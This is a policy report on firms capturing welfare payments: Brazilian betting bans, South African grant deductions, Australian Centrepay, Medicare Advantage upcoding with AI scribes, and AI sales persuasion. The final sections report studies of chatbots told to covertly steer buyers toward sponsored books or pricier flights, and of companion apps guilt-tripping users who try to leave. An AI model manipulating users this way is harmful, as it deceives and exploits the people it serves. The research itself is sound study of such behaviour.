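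Ayres, writing for Reuters, calculated that R$3 billion was around 20% of the programme's monthly budget. But Gabriel Galípolo, the central bank's president, told a Senate inquiry that the sites returned about 85% of what they received to bettors as winnings (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). At that rate, the 5 million people lost about R$450 million, or roughly 3% of the budget.

The betting regulator puts the share returned at 93% to 94%, which would reduce the loss to around R$200 million. The regulator's figure and the central bank's 85% could both be right if they measure different things. A central bank official compared the bank's figure to the money a gambler carries into a casino. Someone who deposits R$100 may bet it several times, and if each round returns 94% on average, about R$85 is left after two or three rounds. A household's budget depends on how much of the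 deposit comes back, so the bank's figure is probably the better guide.

The study was rough because Brazil had not finished regulating the industry, many firms were based abroad, and the bank's staff had to recognise betting payments by their pattern. Better data later supported their estimate that all Brazilians sent betting firms about R$20 billion a month. From January 2025 the firms had to use dedicated bank accounts, which showed monthly transfers of R$20–30 billion. Neither set of data can show that people bet their benefits, since many Bolsa Família households also have other income.

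The transfers were very uneven. The average was R$600 per person but the median was R$100, so half of the 5 million people sent R$100 or less, at most R$250 million in total. The other half sent at least R$2.75 billion, an average of at least R$1,100 each, which is well above the average benefit. Some of them may have withdrawn their winnings and bet them again, in which case the study counted the same money twice.

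Wellington Dias, the social development minister, suspected fraud and asked the federal police to investigate. He called the transactions "incompatible with reality" for people in poverty and said others seemed to be using recipients' tax numbers without their knowledge, according to Assis and Menezes of the trade publication SBC Noticias. Some recipients were astonished to hear that thousands of reais had moved under their names. Criminals could use such accounts to launder money. If Dias is right, part of the R$3 billion did not belong to recipients, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

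Some people know the odds and bet for fun, so not everything that betting firms keep is capture. But there is some evidence of steering. Galípolo recalled a financial industry association's survey in which many people regarded betting as a form of investment. They were mistaken, because bettors as a group lose money. The survey covered the general public, so it doesn't measure how common the mistake is among people on benefits.

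Betting can also cost people more than their lost stakes. The central bank found that people who bet are more likely to default on loans than others with similar incomes. Most of the banks it talks to now treat betting as a sign of risk and charge these borrowers more. The higher default rate doesn't prove that betting causes defaults, because some people may bet to try to pay off debts they already have.

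### Blocking recipients from betting sites

In November 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to stop people from spending social benefits on betting. Officials first tried to block Bolsa Família cards on betting sites. This failed because most recipients get the money by bank transfer, and once deposited, nobody can tell it apart from wages. The Finance Ministry therefore decided to bar recipients from betting with any money.

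It issued the rules on 30 September 2025. A licensed site has to look up each customer's tax number in a government database, which returns only "barred" or "not barred". Sites also have to stop customers from using someone else's number, with measures that include facial recognition, according to a statement by the Ministério da Fazenda (2026). SBC News' *Brazil’s welfare betting ban takes shape while similar moves made in Argentina* reports that the checks apply at registration and login. If an existing customer is found on the list, the site has three days to close the account and return the balance.

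Justice Luiz Fux, who had written the 2024 ruling, suspended part of these rules in December 2025, but the blocks continued. By July 2026 they had reached 2.8 million people on Bolsa Família or BPC, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled (Tribuna Feirense, *Governo bloqueia acesso de 2,8 milhões de beneficiários do Bolsa Família*, 2026). In August the total passed 3 million (Rodrigues, *Mais de 3 milhões com benefícios federais são bloqueados em bets*, 2026), but that figure also includes people with government student loans and people in debt-relief programmes.

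The July figure is about a tenth of all recipients. Dias had said only 3.4% of people on Bolsa Família used betting sites. That figure now looks too low, although some of the people blocked may have tried to register and never placed a bet.

Relatives offer one way around the block. All 27 million people who receive Bolsa Família or BPC are barred from registering, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo bloqueou acesso a bets de 2,8 milhões de beneficiários do BPC* (2026). That is almost exactly the number of Bolsa Família families plus the 5.8 million people on BPC, which suggests that the block covers the person who gets the payment but not other adults in the same home. (Earlier reports that it would affect nearly 60 million people seem to have counted whole families.) In the central bank's study, household members other than the head sent R$1 billion of the R$3 billion. After the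 block, those members may still have been able to bet legally, for themselves or for a barred relative.

People can also get around it by using illegal sites, which have no reason to check the database. The government had blocked 41,000 of them by May 2026, but new ones are easy to set up. Assis and Menezes cite some estimates that illegal operators had as much as 60% of the market. Brazilian bettors are also used to moving between sites. The 25.2 million people who bet legally in 2025 held 87.6 million accounts with different operators, according to gov.br's *Panorama Semestral do mercado regulado de apostas de quota fixa* (2026).

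We don't know how many of the 3 million people stopped betting and how many bet elsewhere. The Finance Ministry agreed only in April 2026 to work with Ipea, a state research institute, on studies of betting's social and economic effects. Until someone measures what barred people spend on betting, we can infer little from the number of blocked accounts about whether they lost less money.

The policy also drew objections like those to the US soda restrictions, because middle-class Brazilians could gamble as much as they liked and recipients could still buy alcohol and tobacco. Dias replied that the aim was to reduce harm, not to stigmatise anyone. In Argentina, the lower house of Salta province approved a similar bill to bar people on a child allowance from casinos and betting shops, with two votes against.

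On 25 September 2026 President Lula banned fixed-odds betting, the main kind of online betting, for everyone. Savarese and Hughes (2026), in *Brazil's President Lula bans online betting ahead of presidential election*, report that his order took effect immediately but needs approval from Congress within 120 days. Sites could not accept new deposits, and customers had until 5 October to withdraw their money. The government also drafted a bill that would make it a crime to use personal data to solicit bettors. Lula said he imposed the ban because betting drove families into debt. Sodre and Ayres (2026), in *Brazil’s Lula bans online betting operations as reelection race tightens*, point out that the first round of a close election was nine days away.

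Betting firms challenged the ban in court, but in November Fux halted lawsuits over it nationwide until the Supreme Court decides whether the ban is constitutional (Fontes, *Fux suspende ações judiciais sobre proibição das bets no Brasil*, 2026). His decision stopped cases brought by 29 firms (Jornal de Brasília, *Decisão de Fux bloqueou ações de 29 bets*, 2026).

A general ban applies to rich and poor alike, which addresses the main objection to the earlier rules. It also leaves researchers with less than a year of data from the period when only recipients were barred. If the ban holds, anyone who still wants to bet will have to use sites operating outside Brazilian law, where the identity checks and the rules on returning customers' money don't apply.

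### Loans repaid from South African grants

Betting firms have to persuade people to send them money, but in South Africa the payments group Net1 could collect debts from recipients of social grants before they could spend the money. In 2012 the government hired Net1's subsidiary Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) to pay grants nationwide, mainly old-age pensions, disability grants and child support. By 2017 CPS was paying about 17 million grants a month.

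Recipients got a bank account and a card through CPS, and other Net1 companies sold them loans (Moneyline), funeral insurance (Smart Life), and airtime and prepaid electricity (Manje Mobile). In *Collateral Damages*, Erin Torkelson (2020) argues that this arrangement turned grants into loan collateral, although the law was meant to stop recipients from pledging them.

Lenders normally charge poor borrowers a lot because many do not repay. Moneyline faced much less of this risk because it knew when each grant would arrive and could take its instalment at once. Rival lenders could not get the same access to the grants, so Net1 faced little competitive pressure to pass much of the saving on through cheaper loans.

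Net1 replied that customers had agreed to the deductions and that its loans were cheaper than the alternatives. In *Money from Nothing* (2014), the anthropologist Deborah James describes informal lenders in South Africa who charged up to 50% a month and kept borrowers' bank cards as security, so a pensioner who needed to borrow may well have been better off with Moneyline.

This defence does not apply to purchases that people say they never made. Black Sash, a human rights organisation, collected complaints from recipients who had lost money to airtime and other deductions they did not recognise. Its campaign, "Hands Off Our Grants", also drew attention to how hard it was to get a refund. Recovering a few rand of airtime may not be worth the phone calls and bus fare, so a seller can keep small sums even when the customer would win the dispute.

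In 2014 the National Credit Regulator tried to cancel Moneyline's registration as a lender, arguing that the company had counted child support and foster grants as income when calculating how much people could afford to borrow.

The courts found it hard to remove CPS because millions of people depended on it for their next payment. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that the government had awarded the contract unlawfully, but let CPS continue so that the grants would not stop. The government then failed to arrange a replacement in time, and in March 2017 the court had to extend the contract for another year. This time the court barred CPS from using recipients' personal data for anything except paying grants, and from inviting them to opt in to marketing.

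The government had meanwhile changed the rules on deductions. From 2016 it allowed only one, for a funeral policy costing up to 10% of the grant (R150 a month on a pension of about R1,500), and none from children's grants. Net1 and other companies challenged how officials applied the rules. In May 2017 a High Court judge in Pretoria held that the rules covered only deductions made before the grant was paid out. Once the money was in a bank account, recipients could authorise debits like any other customer, so most of the group's lending could continue.

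In 2018 the Post Office took over most of the payments, using a new account that protected its users by not allowing debit orders. But recipients can have their grants paid into any bank account, and Net1, now called Lesaka, offers one of its own. It still sells loans and insurance to more than a million grant recipients. Its profit from them is harder to call capture now that they can bank elsewhere, although some who moved to Net1's account in its early years said they had not understood what they were signing.

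### Deductions from Australian benefits

In Australia the state collects money for businesses. Centrepay, a voluntary service that is free for benefit recipients, deducts their bills from their benefits before the money reaches them. Around 600,000 people use it, mainly for rent and electricity. Many value it because it keeps them from falling behind, and landlords who are sure of getting the rent may accept tenants they would otherwise turn away.

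Firms that leased out fridges, televisions and furniture also liked being sure of payment. In 2015 Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, examined their prices in *Cost of Consumer Leases for Household Goods*. Half of the people on benefits in its review paid more than five times the retail price. One clothes dryer lease was equivalent to a loan at 884% interest. Payment through Centrepay lowered the risk that customers would stop paying, which is the risk lessors usually cite to justify high prices.

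The worst losses came from funeral insurance. The Aboriginal Community Benefit Fund, later called Youpla, was a private business that sold policies to Aboriginal families, many of whom wrongly believed it was an Aboriginal organisation. It collected premiums through Centrepay until the government cut off its access in 2017. It collapsed in 2022, leaving thousands of people without the funerals they had paid for.

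A company can even gain from deductions without selling anything. The energy supplier AGL kept receiving Centrepay money from nearly 500 former customers, and in 2024 the Federal Court fined it A$25 million. A deduction that comes out before the benefit arrives is easy to forget, even for people on low incomes, who might be expected to notice a missing A$40.

National law has capped the cost of household leases since 2023. In 2024, after *The Guardian* investigated Centrepay, the government announced that it would remove these leases from the service and require an end date or a target amount for more kinds of deduction. An end date should stop many forgotten payments. Lessors can still ask customers to set up a direct debit from their bank account, as lenders did in South Africa, but the customer can then spend the money on food first and the lessor may not get paid.

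### What most recipients do with cash

Research has found little evidence that people waste cash transfers. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2017) reviewed 19 studies that measured spending on alcohol, tobacco and similar goods, and found that transfers reduced this spending by 0.18 standard deviations on average. The pattern was the same in Latin America, Africa and Asia, whether or not the programme set conditions such as sending children to school.

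Evans and Popova suggest several reasons why people with more money might not buy more beer. Many programmes tell families that the money is for their children, which may work like the labelling effect in SNAP. Many also pay women, who then have more say over the household's spending. Recipients may also hide their drinking from interviewers, but this would distort the comparison only if they hid it more than people who received nothing, which they might do if they feared losing the benefit.

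American trials had similar results. Stockton, California, gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. Alcohol and tobacco made up less than 1% of tracked purchases on the payment cards, but recipients moved around 40% of the money off the cards, and researchers could not track what they bought with it.

A larger trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, and the largest increases were for food, rent and transport. Their savings and other assets grew, but so did their debts, so their net worth barely changed. Someone with a steadier income can sensibly take out a car loan, so more borrowing is not evidence of capture.

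A minority could still lose heavily. Evans and Popova mostly looked at alcohol and tobacco, and many of the studies they reviewed predate betting on phones. Gambling firms can make much of their profit from a small number of customers. In Britain, a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

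An average can hide losses of this kind. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in a trial each lose $500 of their $1,000 monthly payment to a betting site, while the other 980 never gamble. The average gambling loss is then only $10 a month, which a household survey could miss.

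## What happens when the state pays a company on the recipient's behalf?

A company that the state pays directly may be able to earn more by changing the information that sets its payment. Unlike a betting firm, it may not need to persuade the recipient of anything. Researchers have studied this closely in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, people join a private plan, and the government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member. In 2025 these plans covered 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible.

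### How one diagnosis raises the payment

An insurer that received the same sum for everyone would lose money on sick members and try to avoid them. The government therefore multiplies a base rate by a risk score, which depends on each member's age, sex and a few other characteristics, and on the diagnoses the insurer reported for the previous year.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example based on 2022 payments. For an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, the insurer received $6,726 a year based on his age and sex and $1,284 for the diabetes, or $8,010 in total. If the insurer also reported that he had vascular disease, it received another $3,620, which raised the total by 45%.

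The man might see the same doctors and take the same pills as before, and never learn that his record had changed. He loses nothing directly. Taxpayers cover most of the $3,620, and everyone in Medicare pays some of it through higher premiums. If he has vascular disease and needs treatment for it, the payment serves its purpose. The problem arises if private plans record more illness than traditional Medicare would for the same people.

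### Are members of private plans sicker?

Comparing average risk scores in private plans and traditional Medicare cannot show whether private plans record more illness in the same people, because sicker people may choose private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. If sick people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, each group's average changes, but the county's average stays the same because nobody's health has changed. If private plans record more illness in the same people, the county's average rises as more people join. For example, if the share of people in private plans rises by ten percentage points and the county's average score rises by 0.6% as a result, the scores of those who moved must have risen by about 6%.

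Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They assumed that the health of a county's residents did not happen to get worse just as private plans grew there.

Medical tests also suggest that differences in how diagnoses are recorded explain much of the gap. Oseran and co-authors (2025) used laboratory data and found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. However, another study that MedPAC cites found that in the data that determine payments, private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

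Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses by paying staff to reread members' medical charts or by sending a nurse to assess members at home. In 2022, 9 million diagnoses came only from chart reviews, meaning no doctor or hospital reported treating the condition that year. MedPAC estimates that chart reviews and health assessments brought insurers $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the coding gap.

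### How much of the money reaches members?

Insurers cannot simply keep the extra money. Each insurer bids an amount to cover a typical member. If the bid is below a ceiling set by the government, the insurer receives part of the difference to spend mostly on extra benefits, such as dental care, or on lower premiums. Recording more illness among its members raises an insurer's ceiling.

MedPAC illustrates this with two plans that cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month each. One has an average risk score of 0.97 and gets $15 a month per member for extras. The other records more diagnoses, so its score is 1.03 and it gets $52. Most people would sensibly choose the second plan. A plan with top marks for quality but a score of 0.97 would get only $49. Competition therefore rewards insurers for recording illness, and an honest insurer that records less will struggle to attract members.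 Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

In this example, the government pays $37 a month more for the same people. If members get $37 of dental care they value, the insurer has captured nothing, but the public has still paid for something it did not mean to buy. The loss to the public budget can therefore be much larger than the amount the insurer captures.

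Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, measured how much of a payment increase reached members. A law passed in 2000 raised payments in some counties more than in others, so they could compare how plans changed in each. For every extra dollar, premiums fell by 45 cents and benefits improved by 9 cents. The other 46 cents went to insurers, or to the doctors and hospitals they pay.

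Premiums fell by 74 cents for each extra dollar of government payment in the most competitive markets, but by only 13 cents in the least competitive. The payment rules have changed since then, so these shares may no longer hold. But according to MedPAC, 95% of members still live in counties where a few insurers dominate the market.

### The $76 billion estimate and the insurers' reply

MedPAC projects that the government will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, $76 billion (14%) more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only $22 billion of the difference. Another $57 billion comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection, meaning that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the insurer adds any diagnoses. (The two add up to slightly more than $76 billion because plans would otherwise cost a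 little less than traditional Medicare.) Some of the $76 billion pays for extra benefits for members, so it is not an estimate of insurers' profits. The extra spending adds about $175 a year to each person's Medicare premiums, including for people in traditional Medicare, who don't get those benefits.

Insurers dispute these figures. *Memo* (Buck 2026), written for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that put the coding gap at 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC's figure is 10% before a correction that CMS applies. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average. If private plans attract the sicker people within these groups, its estimate is too high. But adding more characteristics hardly changed the result, and several recent studies that used other methods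 found slightly larger gaps than MedPAC did for the same years.

The trade association AHIP (2025) makes a weaker argument. By law, CMS must cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset their heavier coding. AHIP argued that CMS had effectively rebutted MedPAC by choosing not to cut them further. But CMS has never cut them by more than the legal minimum, whatever the estimates were at the time, and its decision about how much to pay plans doesn't measure how much more heavily they code.

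### How the government has changed the formula

The 5.9% cut applies to every insurer, so it penalises those that add few diagnoses and leaves those that add many with much of their gain. CMS phased in a better-targeted formula from 2024 to 2026. It drops some diagnoses that private plans reported unusually often, such as angina. It also pays the same for three levels of diabetes, so an insurer gains nothing by reporting a more severe level. MedPAC estimates that the coding gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, and that the 5.9% cut reduces the 2026 gap to 4%.

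Members seem to have lost little. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports tighter payment rules, cites evidence that insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue and left premiums and benefits largely unchanged. This suggests that much of the money had not been reaching members, though insurers may also have temporarily accepted lower profits to keep customers.

CMS then proposed to update the formula again and raise payments by only 0.09% in 2027. It received a record of nearly 47,000 comments and settled on 2.48%, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) attributes most of the change to a decision to delay the new formula. Newer cost data explain only about 0.4 of the 2.4 points. Including the expected growth in risk scores, insurers will receive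 about $26 billion more than in 2026. The change may be political capture, but we can't tell from the number of comments why officials changed their minds.

CMS did keep one restriction. According to its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), from 2027 it will ignore most chart-review diagnoses that the insurer cannot link to a particular visit. In comments on the proposal, Brookings warned that insurers might find other ways to report some of the same diagnoses.

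Audits have recovered little so far. Government auditors who checked suspicious diagnoses found that medical records did not support 70% of them. The worst included strokes that a doctor's office had reported as happening that year, although no hospital had treated the patient for a stroke. Most of these patients had probably had a stroke in the past. A CMS rule would have applied the error rate in a sample of an insurer's members to its other members, but Humana sued and a federal court struck down the rule in September 2025. CMS has appealed.

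Audits of two Medicare Advantage plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

### Does AI raise the bills?

Insurers find profitable diagnoses by searching long patient charts for a few words, which AI does cheaply. MedPAC notes that some insurers and their contractors already use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in revenue. Lawsuits allege that some insurers search charts for new diagnoses but don't check whether the ones they have already reported are correct.

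Doctors are adopting a different tool, the AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the notes. In a survey cited in GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), the share of clinicians who used AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Scribes save time and seem to reduce burnout. They can also raise bills, because US doctors charge more for complex visits and fuller notes can justify a higher charge. According to Advisory Board (2026), scribes often suggest codes that a doctor might have left out.

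Early results suggest that doctors record more illness when they use a scribe. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that the number of diagnoses that count towards risk scores rose by 14% per visit at Riverside Health in Virginia. That figure comes from the company that sells the scribe. In a study at Texas Oncology, doctors recorded 4.1 diagnoses per visit with a scribe, up from 3.0.

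Larger datasets provide weaker evidence of the cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that visits at six health systems shifted towards more expensive codes between 2018 and 2024. But few doctors had AI scribes for most of that time, and the rules for choosing a code changed in 2021. Hospitals were also recording more severe illness long before these tools spread. Crespin and co-authors, cited in *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, estimated that coding accounted for up to two-thirds of the growth in the most severe hospital cases in five states. They put the cost at $14.6 billion in 2019.

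Some of the extra income comes from seeing more patients, so patients get something for that part of the money. A study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres found that AI scribes brought in at least $167 more per doctor each month and slightly increased weekly visits (mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*).

Hospitals call the claims about AI and coding unsubstantiated. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to ageing patients and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. But Caroline Pearson, who heads a health technology institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers agreed in private that it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Insurers and providers have opposite interests in how much doctors bill, so their agreement is some evidence for the claims.

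### Missing records and inflated records

Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, notes that some people use "upcoding" to mean fraud, while others include any coding that is higher than it would be if payment did not depend on it. Coding can be higher because a scribe records a heart condition the doctor forgot to write down, which may help the next doctor treat the patient better, or because software inflates the record by listing an old stroke as a new one.

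Accurate records can still lead to overpayment. Suppose ten people have the same disease. Care costs $5,000 a year for each of the five worst cases and $1,000 for each of the others. Doctors in traditional Medicare, who mostly earn nothing extra for recording a diagnosis, record only the five worst cases. The government uses their data to set its prices, so it pays insurers about $5,000 for each person with the diagnosis. An insurer that correctly records all ten receives about $50,000 for care that costs $30,000.

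Recent maternity data may be an example of this. At the hospitals where recorded complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with a recorded diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss rose from 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% in early 2025, but treatment for it did not rise to match. Many of these women may really have had mild anaemia that needed no treatment. Medwave (2026), a billing company, reports an estimate that heavier coding added about $22 million to maternity spending, and says researchers don't think it is fraud. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* says the researchers do not claim that AI caused the increase.

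Auditors could tell missing records from inflated ones by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky suggest. But GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy, and some tools do not keep the recordings.

### Insurers respond with their own software

An insurer can benefit when doctors record more in one part of its business and less in another. The government pays it more for a Medicare Advantage member with an extra diagnosis, but it has to pay the doctor more for a visit billed under a more expensive code. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher charge. CMS has announced that it will use more human coders and "enhanced technology" to audit private Medicare plans.

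Dai, Kvedar and Polsky warn of an arms race between clinics and insurers. If AI scribes raise the average bill by 10% and insurers respond by cutting their rates by 9%, clinics with the software would earn about what they did before, minus its cost. A clinic that could not afford the software would earn 9% less for the same work.

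## Can AI get people to pay more or buy what they would not otherwise choose?

AI could increase sales to people on low incomes even if it is no better than a human at persuading them, because it makes each attempt much cheaper. Suppose a company earns $300 from each sale and 2% of the people it calls buy something, so each call brings in $6 on average. If a human caller costs $8 per call, the company loses an average of $2 per call and has no reason to phone anyone. If an AI system makes the calls for $0.20 each at the same success rate, the company earns an average of $5.80 per call.

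At the same success rate, human callers need a product that earns at least $400 per sale, while AI callers need only $10. Few people on benefits can buy something that earns the seller $400 unless a programme pays for it, as federal aid did at for-profit colleges, but almost anyone with a monthly payment can buy something that earns the seller $10.

The AI caller can also be much worse at selling than the human and still break even. If a successful call is worth $300, the AI needs to succeed on one call in 1,500, while the human needs to succeed on about one in 38.

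*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese online lender's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. The company left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers permanently and passed larger ones to human callers within six days. Among debts close to that limit, AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers after a month, and 5 points less after a year. Once wages were subtracted, though, AI did as well as humans on the small debts.

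Those AI callers date from around 2021, before ChatGPT. A newer system, described in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), nearly matched humans on the routine parts of a sales call but was weaker at persuading people and answering objections.

Cheap calls could also become unprofitable if every company phones everyone, because people will stop answering. At a success rate of 0.05%, even a $0.20 call loses money.

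### Sales agents in online shops

In written chats, AI may already sell as well as people do. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The study randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups that saw the site as usual, could chat with Javo, or could chat with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, in an identical window. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with the company's own staff.

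Javo, a chatbot, raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having none (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%), although only 8% of visitors used it. On the sites with human staff, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo later bought, booked or became a sales lead, against 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A chat cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person, or about $0.53 and $30 for each chat that led to a purchase, booking or lead. At those costs, a shop that makes $5 on a typical order could easily afford Javo but not human staff.

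These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, did not register the study in advance, and found many of the sites through his own business network. It is also odd that adding GPT-5.2 to a site appears to have reduced its sales by about 6%. Visitors offered Javo spent 10% more than those offered no chatbot, but 17% more than those offered GPT-5.2. Unhelpful chats might put customers off, or the difference may be chance, since the margins of error are wide.

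Older models raised sales in a larger company's tests. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments on an international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024, each covering tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with no such service. AI improvements to search and product descriptions raised sales by 2% to 3%. Together, the four uses that increased sales brought in about $5 a year per customer, mostly because more people bought something, not because each buyer spent more.

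Higher sales are not capture if the chatbot helped people find what they wanted. Customers in both studies returned goods no more often than those in the comparison groups, and ratings on the shopping platform did not fall. This is mild evidence against steering, because some people who feel tricked by a purchase will return it. But others won't bother, and a customer who never hears about a better product has no reason to complain. Fang and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase in sales came from better information and how much from more persuasive wording.

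These experiments also do not show that people spent more in total, since a shop's extra sales may come from its competitors. Someone on a fixed benefit can spend more in one shop only by spending less elsewhere, saving less or borrowing.

Javo told customers that it was an AI, which used to put buyers off. In a study of loan renewal calls by Luo and co-authors (2019), AI callers did as well as proficient staff when customers did not know they were talking to a machine, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the AI disclosed at the start that it was one. Customers may have got used to AI since then, and people who open a chat window themselves are probably more receptive than people who get a phone call.

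### Chatbots that work for a sponsor

Customers expect a shop's sales agent to promote the shop's goods, but they may take a general chatbot for a neutral adviser. Werner and co-authors (2024) found early experimental evidence that a chatbot can steer people's purchases without their noticing. But early experiments in this field used choices between two options or constrained lab settings, so they could not show what would happen in a shop with thousands of products.

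Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a more realistic test. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the others. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop, and the chatbot versions ran on five leading AI models.

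Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed nothing. The last column below shows the average score.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
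| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Putting these books first therefore made little difference, while telling the model to promote them almost tripled their share compared with the search page. With the labels and warning, their share was about six points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

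The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and tailored the pitch to the reader, but success was most strongly associated with adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and blandly. A reader who checked every statement about the sponsored book might find nothing wrong.

After choosing a book, readers could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions, so readers the chatbot had persuaded seemed to value their choice as much as anyone else. One reason may be that the chatbot picked from the five books that best matched each request, including one sponsored book, so the sponsored book was often a reasonable choice.

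The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, compared with 1 point on the search page. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after a persuasive chat changed their minds. This is fairly direct evidence of steering, though some people may have switched because the trick annoyed them rather than because the book disappointed them.

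Participants spent none of their own money and used the shop only once. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which of several similar products people take, but not that it can get them to spend more.

People lose more when the sponsored product is also worse value. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, after only a gentle instruction from the chatbot's operator. The paper's own test of 12 models closely reproduced the main result. These tests did not measure what customers bought.

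The same researchers found that users could largely defeat the instruction by briefly asking for a table. Ten open models then recommended the sponsored option 47 times less often on average, and two OpenAI models stopped recommending it altogether. The request is free, but people who don't suspect a problem may never make it. In the book experiment, only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

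### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

AI companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. An AI model played the user and said goodbye 200 times on each app. Five of the apps sometimes replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. They did so in 37% of cases on average, from 14% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

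The researchers then tried these replies on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a test companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. In the control group, the companion wished them a peaceful day, and they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 in the control group. Replies that used guilt or pressure kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

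Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send extra messages in all the manipulative versions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

The study measured time and messages, not spending, and a minute of someone's attention is worth very little to an app. The tactics may also drive customers away. In a further experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app. The tactics would be more profitable if they worked on someone trying to cancel a paid subscription, but the study did not test this.

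### One conversation or eight weeks

Researchers who test AI persuasion usually arrange a single conversation and measure its effect straight away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this method with something closer to everyday use. They recruited US voters to use an AI assistant for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

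- **Hidden persuasion.** The assistant argued against the person's own view on UBI whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Control.** People used the ordinary assistant, and at the end had a chat about autumn.
- **Single conversation.** People used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

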